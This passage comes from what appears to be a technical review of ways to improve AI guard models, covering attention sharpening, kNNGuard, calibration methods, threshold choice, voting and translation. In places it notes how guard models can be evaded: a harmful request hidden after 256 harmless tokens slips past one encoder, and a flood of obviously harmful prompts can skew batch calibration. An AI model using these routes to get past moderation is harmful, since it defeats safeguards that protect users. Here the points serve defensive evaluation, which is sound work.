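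Sharpening the most selective 1% of heads does not hurt performance, even at a temperature of 0.1. With 10% of heads, F1 peaks at a temperature of 0.5 and falls by more than 8 points at 0.1, probably because the additional heads more often give their highest score to the wrong token. On texts of 256 words, this strongest setting does worse than no sharpening, with an F1 of 79.0 against 82.7.

Sharpening causes fewer false alarms than chunked detection. On SafetyNIAH, sharpening raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 21.9%, while chunked detection raised it to 29.4%. On two other test sets, made from long model responses, sharpening lowered the rate from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. Sharpening keeps every "unsafe" verdict, so it can't have removed genuine false alarms. Most likely, some guard models had given unreadable answers, which the tests count as errors, and sharpening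 made more of the answers readable.

### Comparing hidden states with labelled examples

An operator can compare a model's hidden states with those of known examples instead of changing the model's attention. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) does this with an ordinary language model that has no safety fine-tuning. Its standard setup uses a bank of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts, which the operator can edit to change the policy.

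The method runs each bank prompt through the model once and stores the last token's hidden state at nine layers. It does the same with a new prompt and finds the 13 most similar bank prompts at each layer. These neighbours vote on the verdict, and closer ones count for more. If neighbour $i$ is at distance $d_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected prompt and 0 for an allowed one, the score at layer $\ell$ is

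$$s_\ell = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

With only three neighbours, two rejected at distances of 0.2 and 0.4 and one allowed at 0.5, the score would be (5 + 2.5) / (5 + 2.5 + 2), or 0.79. kNNGuard then averages the nine layer scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two halves of the bank well.

A small sentence encoder, which turns a text into one vector, provides another score in the same way. If one score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, kNNGuard uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two.

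Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by the company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six kinds of prompts and a processing time of 47 milliseconds per prompt. Building the bank took about eight seconds. In three of the six categories, the task is to judge whether prompts fit a topic such as coding or medicine, and kNNGuard scored 95% to 99% on these. If 87.4% is a simple average, its F1 on the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was about 77%. Nemotron Safety Guard V2 averaged 79.2% on the safety tests relevant to it, so kNNGuard's lead comes largely from topic control. The company notes that results for different guardrails are not fully comparable.

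### kNNGuard on long prompts

kNNGuard has its own problems with long texts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it with two models of about 4 billion parameters on Aegis 2.0, a content-moderation dataset. Using hidden states alone, average AUC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of over 1,000 tokens, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The combined score fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721.

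Ronchetti gives three reasons for these failures. Hidden states change systematically with text length, so a long prompt is a poor match for a bank of short ones. The sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. The last token's hidden state has to represent the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage.

The audit tested several fixes without changing any weights. One was a mixed bank of short and long examples. Another used separate banks, so that kNNGuard compares a prompt only with examples of similar length. Ronchetti also replaced the encoder with one that can read the whole prompt. Window pooling scores the hidden state at every 256th token, uses the encoder to score overlapping pieces of the text, and averages the two highest scores from each. The table shows AUC on prompts of over 1,000 tokens. The fixes in its last two rows were added to the separate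 banks.

| Setup | Hidden states | Sentence encoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate short and long banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| + encoder for long texts | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| + window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Separate banks gave the best combined score but need another 100 labelled examples. They left results on short prompts unchanged, while the mixed bank made those results slightly worse. Window pooling gave the best score from hidden states. Averaging the top two windows worked better than taking the maximum (AUC 0.828 against 0.815) because the average depends less on a single outlier.

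Surprisingly, the best combined result uses the encoder that ignores everything after 256 tokens. Ronchetti found signs of harm throughout these long prompts, with the first, middle and last pieces almost equally informative. In SafetyNIAH, by contrast, the harm is confined to one short passage. An attacker who put a harmful request after 256 harmless tokens would hide it from that encoder, so window pooling may be the safer choice despite its lower score here. The audit didn't test inserted passages, and its longest prompt had only 6,459 tokens.

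Ronchetti also tested whether kNNGuard can tell if an answer is supported by a source document. With hidden states alone, AUC fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones, and the best fix raised the long-input AUC only to 0.607. Window pooling didn't help because the answer comes at the end of the input, so hidden states from earlier windows contain no information about it. The short and long examples come from different datasets, which may explain part of the drop, but the result still suggests that comparing windows with a bank will not detect harm that depends on how distant parts of a text relate.

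### Replacing a guard model or improving it

kNNGuard replaces a guard model more than it improves one. It uses a different model, sets its policy through its own bank and never consults the existing guard model's verdict. An operator who adopts it gets a new classifier with its own errors, and any weakness in the old guard model remains.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt's hidden states with the average hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts. With the general model OLMo 2 7B, this method reached an average F1 of 90.2 on eight datasets, against 88.9 for WildGuard, the best guard model tested. The paper presents the method as an alternative to guard models. It isn't strictly training-free, because it fits a small classifier to labelled prompts.

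Reading the hidden states of the guard model itself comes closer to improving it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On labelled texts, they compare each feature's activation in safe and unsafe examples:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\text{sd}_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \text{sd}_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

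Here $\mu_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ and $\text{sd}_j$ is its standard deviation. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest $s_j$. At each token, they multiply each of these features' activations by its $s_j$, add up the results, and flag the text if the total passes a threshold. With Qwen3Guard 8B, this raised average F1 from 84.4 to 90.8 on prompts and from 77.7 to 84.3 on responses.

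The gain on responses comes entirely from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where F1 rose from 63.2 to 88.8. F1 fell by 2 to 4 points on the other two. Fang and colleagues chose the features using examples from public safety benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from learning how a particular dataset labels harm. They also applied the method to Qwen3 8B, the general model Qwen3Guard was made from, and reached F1 scores of about 80 to 85 on three datasets. Much of the information the method reads may therefore come from the general model rather than from the training that turned it into a guard model.

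## Correcting harm scores and thresholds

An operator who can see a guard model's harm scores but not its internal states can still correct the scores to reduce overconfidence, or move the threshold to suit the traffic. A method that fixes overconfidence may do nothing about a badly suited threshold.

### Expected calibration error

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the label it chose, so a harm score of 0.03 is 97% confidence in "safe". Of 100 verdicts with 97% confidence, about 97 should be correct.

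Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts and three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
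|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 20 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 98% | 85% | 13 points | 7.8 |

The ECE is 10.8%, and the model is overconfident in every bin. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins and regard an ECE above 10% as poor.

A low ECE doesn't make a model a good classifier. In the response test set of WildGuardMix, a public AI safety dataset, 285 of 1,725 responses are unsafe. A model that gave every response a harm score of 0.165 would have an ECE of about zero and would never flag anything.

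Good calibration lets an operator calculate a threshold without labelled data. Suppose the operator considers missing a harmful text nine times as bad as a false alarm. Passing a text with harm score $s$ then has an expected loss of $9s$, and flagging it has an expected loss of $1-s$, so the operator should flag it if $s$ is at least 0.1. This only works if about one in ten texts scored 0.1 is really unsafe.

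### How well calibrated guard models are

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

Jailbreak attacks made calibration much worse. On a set of attack prompts, the six models that can judge prompts had an average ECE of 51%. On the responses to those prompts, the average for all nine models was 20%. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 on the attack prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%.

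Overconfidence can't explain all of these calibration errors, because it can't raise ECE above the share of wrong verdicts. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 unsafe prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 13% but had an ECE of 32.6%. Either the model was underconfident about many prompts it flagged correctly, or Liu and colleagues calculated ECE from the harm score instead of the model's confidence in its chosen label.

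Newer guard models are better calibrated on familiar inputs. In *UniGuard*, the smallest Qwen3Guard has an ECE between 2% and 9% on eight standard tests of prompts and responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher average of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard on different tests. The paper's own guard model, which compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", averaged 8.8%. Calibration also varies between model families. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), Granite Guardian was relatively well calibrated from the start, while Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23% to 29% on one test set after training had reduced it.

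The good results don't carry over to unfamiliar formats. The table gives ECE (in %) from *UniGuard* for ATBench (records of agents' actions), PolicyGuardBench (agents' compliance with a stated policy) and DynaBench (conversations judged by a custom policy).

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
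| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 |

Every model has an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks, including the last three models, which their developers built for agent records or custom policies. Correcting the scores can only partly fix this. For example, the smallest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 9.8 on ATBench, so its main problem is wrong verdicts.

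### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit margin $m$ by a positive number $T$ before computing the harm score:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.125. This temperature is unrelated to the one in attention-head sharpening. Fitting $T$ requires labelled texts. Liu and colleagues searched between 0 and 5 for the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

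Temperature scaling can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. A score is above 0.5 exactly when the margin is positive, and dividing the margin by a positive $T$ doesn't change its sign. Unsafe recall, false positive rate and F1 therefore stay the same.

At any other threshold, temperature scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. With $T = 2$ and a threshold of 0.8, for example, the operator flags the texts whose original score was at least 0.94.

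The method matters more when the operator combines scores, and it can cause false positives. A temperature that makes "unsafe" scores less extreme also raises the low scores of harmless segments. Suppose each of the eight segments of a harmless text scores 0.02. Noisy-OR, which treats the scores as independent probabilities of harm, combines them into a score of 0.15, and the text passes. With $T = 2$, each segment scores 0.125, the combined score is 0.66, and the operator flags the text. The operator would have to choose a new threshold for the combined score.

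The temperature also depends on the texts used to fit it. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest, whose 450 prompts resemble neither ordinary traffic nor model responses. They then repeated the fit for three models with only 100 examples from WildGuardMix, and tested both versions on that dataset's test set:

| Guard model | Task | ECE, uncorrected | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
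| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred examples of the right kind were worth more than 450 of the wrong kind.

### Contextual calibration

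Contextual calibration, which needs no data, divides the probability of each label by the probability that label got for a blank input. If the blank has a harm score of $b$, and the two results are rescaled to add up to 1, a text with harm score $s$ gets the corrected score

$$s' = \frac{s/b}{s/b + (1-s)/(1-b)}$$

The corrected score is 0.5 when $s$ equals $b$, and it increases with $s$. So flagging texts with a corrected score of at least 0.5 is the same as flagging texts with an original score of at least $b$, which means contextual calibration moves the threshold to the blank input's score.

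The correction drastically changes Llama Guard 2's output. Its harm score for a blank prompt is 1.1%, so after the correction it flags every prompt that originally scored above 1.1%. A score of 5% rises to 83%.

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank input should favour neither label. That makes sense for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but a blank prompt is safe, so a guard model is right to give it a low harm score. The method treats this correct score as a bias to remove.

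A neutral input is even harder to find for responses. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 2 a blank response to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The average harm score was 37% after safe prompts and 79% after unsafe ones, although a blank response is harmless. When the prompt was blank too, the score was 0.8%. Contextual calibration uses this 0.8% score for every conversation.

### Batch calibration

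Batch calibration instead sets $b$ in the formula above to the average harm score of a batch of unlabelled texts, so the threshold moves to that average.

This works if safe and unsafe texts are about equally common. Otherwise, the average mostly reflects the mix of texts and says little about the model's bias. Suppose a guard model gives unsafe texts an average score of 0.95 and safe texts an average of 0.02:

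| Unsafe share of the batch | Average score (new threshold) | A score of 0.10 becomes | A score of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.485 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.029 | 0.79 | over 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

If 1% of the texts in a batch were unsafe, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the operator would flag a text that scored only 0.10, and if every text were unsafe, the operator would pass one that scored 0.90. An attacker could exploit this by sending many obviously harmful prompts to raise the average, then sending a less obvious one that scores below the new threshold.

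### Results for each guard model

The next table gives average ECE (in %) over the seven prompt datasets in Liu and colleagues' study. Each value in the second column is also the threshold that contextual calibration produces.

| Guard model | Harm score of a blank prompt | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
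| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 70.6% | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 46.9% | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average by less than 3 points for each of five models and raised it by almost 10 points for the sixth, WildGuard, though Liu and colleagues call the method "impressively effective" on prompts.

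Some of these gains come from the choice of test sets. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts are all unsafe, so a lower threshold can't cause a false alarm on them. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on these two sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly safe. Without the two all-unsafe sets, contextual calibration raised Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 20.7% to 22.0%.

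Batch calibration increases calibration error most on the same two sets. It raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 30.6% on HarmBench. On XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, it lowered ECE from 5.0% to 3.8%.

These are the averages for four response datasets:

| Guard model | Harm score with prompt and response blank | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
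|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 26.9% | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.8% | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.2% | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 70.6% | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 46.9% | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench (Llama 2) | 1.2% | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 8.3% | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
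| MD-Judge | 10.7% | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 22.3% | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Contextual calibration, which corrects for the harm score a model gives a blank input, made seven of the nine models worse. All five models that gave a blank input a score below 11% got worse by 7 to 22 points, because the correction gave them a very low threshold. The defensive Aegis Guard gives a blank input a score of 71%, so the correction raised its threshold and improved its performance by 7 points.

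Temperature scaling is the safer choice for responses. It improved calibration for eight of the nine models, though by little more than 3 points at best, and worsened it for MD-Judge, which was the best calibrated to begin with. The tables for corrected scores give only ECE, so they don't show how many verdicts changed or in which direction.

*UniGuard* compares the methods on a newer model and finds larger gains. On the three unfamiliar formats, the model had an average ECE of 30.0% without calibration. Temperature scaling lowered this to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict each task's temperature, lowered it to 10.2%, and building calibration into the guard model's own training lowered it to 7.9%. F1 stayed almost the same across all methods.

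### Choosing a threshold directly

All three corrections have the form $(m - c)/T$, where contextual and batch calibration set the shift $c$ and temperature scaling sets $T$. None of them changes which of two texts has the higher score. When an operator compares a single text's score with a threshold, applying a correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. An operator with labelled examples can therefore skip the corrections, try a range of thresholds and keep the best one.

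The gain can be large when a guard model ranks texts well but has a badly placed threshold. Lek and colleagues measured both AUPRC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher AUPRC than their own model (89.8 against 84.5) but a lower F1 (68.9 against 77.6). The gap between the two measures was wider for ShieldGemma 2B, which had an AUPRC of 90.9 and an F1 of 26.2 on SafeRLHF, a set of model responses.

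Moving the threshold requires scores that differ from one another, which some guard models don't provide. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined GuardReasoner-VL, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the verdict, 99.8% of its scores are practically 0 or 1. With the threshold set to hold the false positive rate to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard model, which gives a score without any reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.5%.

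The operator also has to decide what makes a threshold "best", and maximising F1 can select a very bad one. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a test set called FlexBench, in which each text has one of five severity levels, from benign to extreme. A strict policy counts only benign text as safe, a moderate policy also allows low-severity text, and a loose policy allows moderate-severity text too. For each policy, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on a separate validation set. The table shows the resulting F1 on the test set.

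| Guard model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

The last row follows from the share of unsafe texts, which is 50% under the strict policy, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. In four cases, a tuned guard model has the same F1 as flagging everything, so the search had almost certainly chosen a threshold close to zero. An operator can avoid this by setting a maximum false positive rate and then choosing the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

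Ding and colleagues take the differences in F1 between policies as evidence that guard models can't adapt to changes in strictness. But F1 also depends on the share of texts that the policy counts as unsafe, so it can fall under a looser policy even if a guard model's error rates stay the same.

A threshold may also stop working when the traffic changes. *UniGuard* tested a system in which the guard model decides only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other texts to a reviewer. The paper set the threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases in the development data. On the three unfamiliar formats, the model decided only 34% to 42% of cases without calibration training and 73% to 78% with it.

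### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard offers a simpler option that works without access to scores. Users can choose its strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, or its loose mode, which counts them as safe.

The Qwen Team had few texts that people had labelled controversial, so it used disagreements between models to assign the label. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe texts. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team labelled a text controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, much like a band of harm scores around 0.5.

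The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model with and without this label. The table gives their F1 scores on three prompt datasets.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| Three labels, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 |
| Three labels, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

The better mode beats the two-label version by 5 to 10 points, but the two-label version wasn't adapted to each dataset. Moving its threshold might have given the same gain, and the report doesn't include that comparison.

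The choice of mode matters less for responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, F1 differs by at most 6.3 points between modes on seven English response datasets. The choice matters much more for prompts in some other languages. On the English portion of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the same model scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. In 30 less common languages, it averages 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. An operator who picked loose mode after testing only English prompts could miss a lot of harmful text in other languages.

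### FlexGuard, a model trained for adjustable strictness

A harm score gives the probability that a text is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A guard model can score a mild insult higher than a vague question about explosives because the insult more clearly breaks its policy. Raising the threshold could then let the question through and still block the insult, which is the opposite of what an operator with a loose policy wants.

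Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard, a guard model that gives a severity score from 0 to 100. To get training labels, they had a larger language model score texts according to written rules for each kind of harm. They then rescaled the scores so that texts originally labeled "safe" fell between 0 and 40 and those labeled "unsafe" between 40 and 100. After ordinary fine-tuning on these labels, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for naming the right category and coming close to the target score.

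The operator can use preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies, or choose thresholds with labelled examples. The table gives average F1 over the three policies on FlexBench. The last row shows a version trained from the same base model using only safe and unsafe labels.

| Guard model | Threshold | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | Preset | 80.3 | 78.7 |
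| FlexGuard | Tuned | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Tuned | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Two-label version | Tuned | 64.3 | 64.6 |

FlexGuard beats a tuned Qwen3Guard even with its preset thresholds, so an operator without labelled data could still adjust its strictness. But the comparison favours FlexGuard, because its training labels and FlexBench use the same definitions of severity. Its lead mostly disappears on public test sets with their own labels, where it averages 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode, and 88.3 on responses, against 87.6 for Qwen3Guard. Ding and colleagues tested FlexGuard only in English.

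## Combining repeated verdicts, reworded inputs and several guard models

Adding another verdict on the same text can change which of two texts scores higher, whereas correcting a guard model's scores doesn't. To get another verdict, an operator can sample a reasoning guard model several times, score a translated or reworded version of the text, or run a different guard model. All three require extra calls, and they help only if the verdicts aren't all wrong on the same texts.

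### When repetition changes nothing

Most guard models give their verdict in the first token. The same text produces the same logits each time, so always taking the more likely label gives the same verdict on every call. Sampling the label doesn't add information. With a harm score of 0.40, about 40% of the samples will be "unsafe", so a majority vote over many samples will give "safe", which the score already implied.

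When a hosted model returns labels without scores, repeated calls can help. If the service allows random sampling, the share of "unsafe" answers over 20 calls with the same input gives a rough estimate of the hidden score.

Identical calls sometimes give different answers even with random sampling switched off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*) reran 700 prompts through a chat model with various defences, 6.3% of the responses changed. The way a server groups requests affects rounding errors, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. For a guard model, this should matter only for texts that score very close to the threshold.

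Repetition makes more sense for guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning and reach a different verdict. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats these models as a separate class from classifiers. The share of samples that end in "unsafe" might also be a better score than the model's own, since Na found that almost all of GuardReasoner-VL's scores are practically 0 or 1 once it has finished reasoning.

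### What a majority vote can gain

If three verdicts are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 80%, the majority is right 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%, of the time. If the three verdicts share all their errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single verdict. Voting also makes a bad guard model worse. With $p$ at 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

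Repeated samples from one model fall somewhere in between, because some texts are harder for it than others. Suppose a guard model is always right on 70% of texts and right a third of the time on the rest:

| Texts | One verdict right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (70%) | 100% | 100% |
| Hard (30%) | 33% | 26% |
| All | 80% | 78% |

This model is also right 80% of the time on average, but voting lowers its accuracy. Voting corrects occasional errors on texts the model usually gets right, but it makes errors more frequent on texts it usually gets wrong.

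### Measured results for repeated sampling

Four studies measured the effect of repeated sampling on related tasks, but none of them tested guard models.

The closest task is detecting deceptive proposals in online organisations whose members vote on changes that software then carries out. A deceptive proposal describes something harmless but contains code that does something else, such as transferring funds to the proposer. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had a general language model compare each description with what the code does and took the majority verdict over several passes. They tested this on 144 labelled proposals:

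| Passes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.9% | 93.2% | 0.812 | $0.016 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 97.7% | 0.843 | $0.048 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 97.7% | 0.839 | $0.080 |
| 7 | 72.9% | 97.7% | 0.835 | $0.112 |

The gain stops at three passes, and Cai and colleagues attribute the higher recall to two borderline proposals that a single pass missed and every vote caught. Changing the prompt helped far more than voting. When they simply asked GPT-4o whether the code did anything hidden or malicious, F1 was only 0.529. The prompt used for the results in the table requires the model to find a passage in the description that justifies each action.

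Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found almost no benefit from voting over repeated answers. They gave eight models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under three conditions, including with and without retrieved documents, and usually sampled 20 answers per question. On average, voting changed accuracy and each measure of harmful errors by less than half a point, because the models nearly always repeated their answers. Without documents, their average consistency was 96.7 on a scale where 100 means all samples agree.

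*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions about law and safety, with each model answering every question five times. Voting over those answers raised average accuracy for 18 models. The least consistent model, Vicuna 7B, gained the most, while the most consistent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed. Vicuna 13B, which was right only about 30% of the time, lost 0.6 points.

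Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured how often voting replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They tested two models of at most 1 billion parameters, each at full and reduced numerical precision, on two sets of mathematics problems. Compared with using the model's single most likely answer, a vote over five samples changed 4% to 12.5% of answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations and fell by 3 points in the eighth.

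In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. This can't happen with a guard model that chooses between two labels, because the winning label always has at least three votes. Voting would make such a model less accurate only on texts where most of its samples are wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tried voting only when the model's first answer looked uncertain. This cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of voting every time, though the accuracy figure is imprecise. An operator could do the same with a reasoning guard model by drawing two samples and adding a third only if they disagree, which always gives the same verdict as voting with all three.

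### Scoring reworded versions

Rewording the input can change the verdict even of a deterministic guard model. *Guarding the Meaning* measured how often paraphrases with the same meaning changed the label, depending on the guard model's confidence:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous (score 0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
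| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |

The first group may contain few texts, given round figures such as 50% and 60%. Still, a single score in the ambiguous range depends a lot on wording, and averaging the scores of several paraphrases should make it more stable.

Paraphrasing will probably catch few of the harmful texts that a guard model confidently labels safe, since labels in that group almost never changed when the texts were paraphrased. But most texts in the group are presumably harmless, so the labels on the harmful ones may change more often than the group's average.

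Rewording had much less effect in a test of guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, most of them general models with a safety prompt. They reworded the user's request in six ways and left the rest of the input unchanged. As a control, they changed only the spacing. Averaged over the six rewordings, each general model's rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 percentage points above its rate in the control. The effect may be smaller than in the paraphrase results because the request is only a small part of what these guards read.

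In the control, changing the spacing altered 12.7% of verdicts from gpt-oss-120b and 6.1% of those from GLM 5.2. A verdict change after rewording may therefore be noise.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested voting over altered inputs on Vicuna 7B, a chat model rather than a guard model. The system ran four copies of each prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped, and took the majority result. This lowered the success rate of a jailbreak attack from 74% to 65% but raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 8% to 20%.

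### Translating before classification

Many guard models work best in English. *MrGuard* (2025) describes an English-specialised guard model that flags an unsafe prompt in English but misses the same prompt in Chinese. Translating the input into English first lets an operator use such a model on other languages without retraining it.

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a system built this way. One module detects the language, a second translates anything that isn't English, and a third gives the verdict. Attackers sometimes hide a harmful request among sentences in other languages, so the second module translates such prompts piece by piece.

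The broadest test is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxicity classifiers in 17 languages. Most of these classifiers are much smaller than guard models. Translating text into English before classifying it worked better than classifying the original in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier trained on similar data was available, but in only three of seven when one was.

The 13 wins somewhat overstate the benefit, because the study used the test results to pick the best combination of translator and classifier for each language. When the same multilingual classifier was used on both the original and the translated text, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

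The study also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, which is closer to a guard model than the small classifiers are. Translation improved its accuracy in six of seven languages with little online text. But with the small classifiers, translation helped more in languages with more online text and better translations, so it may help least in some of the languages where an operator most needs it.

Translation models can also refuse to translate toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B did this in the Meta study, and fine-tuning it for translation lowered the refusal rate in every language. *CultureGuard* (2025), which translated training data for a guard model, used Google Translate partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text.

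A fact-checking study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), shows both the gain from translation and what it leaves unsolved. These are the accuracies of two general models when they received the correct evidence:

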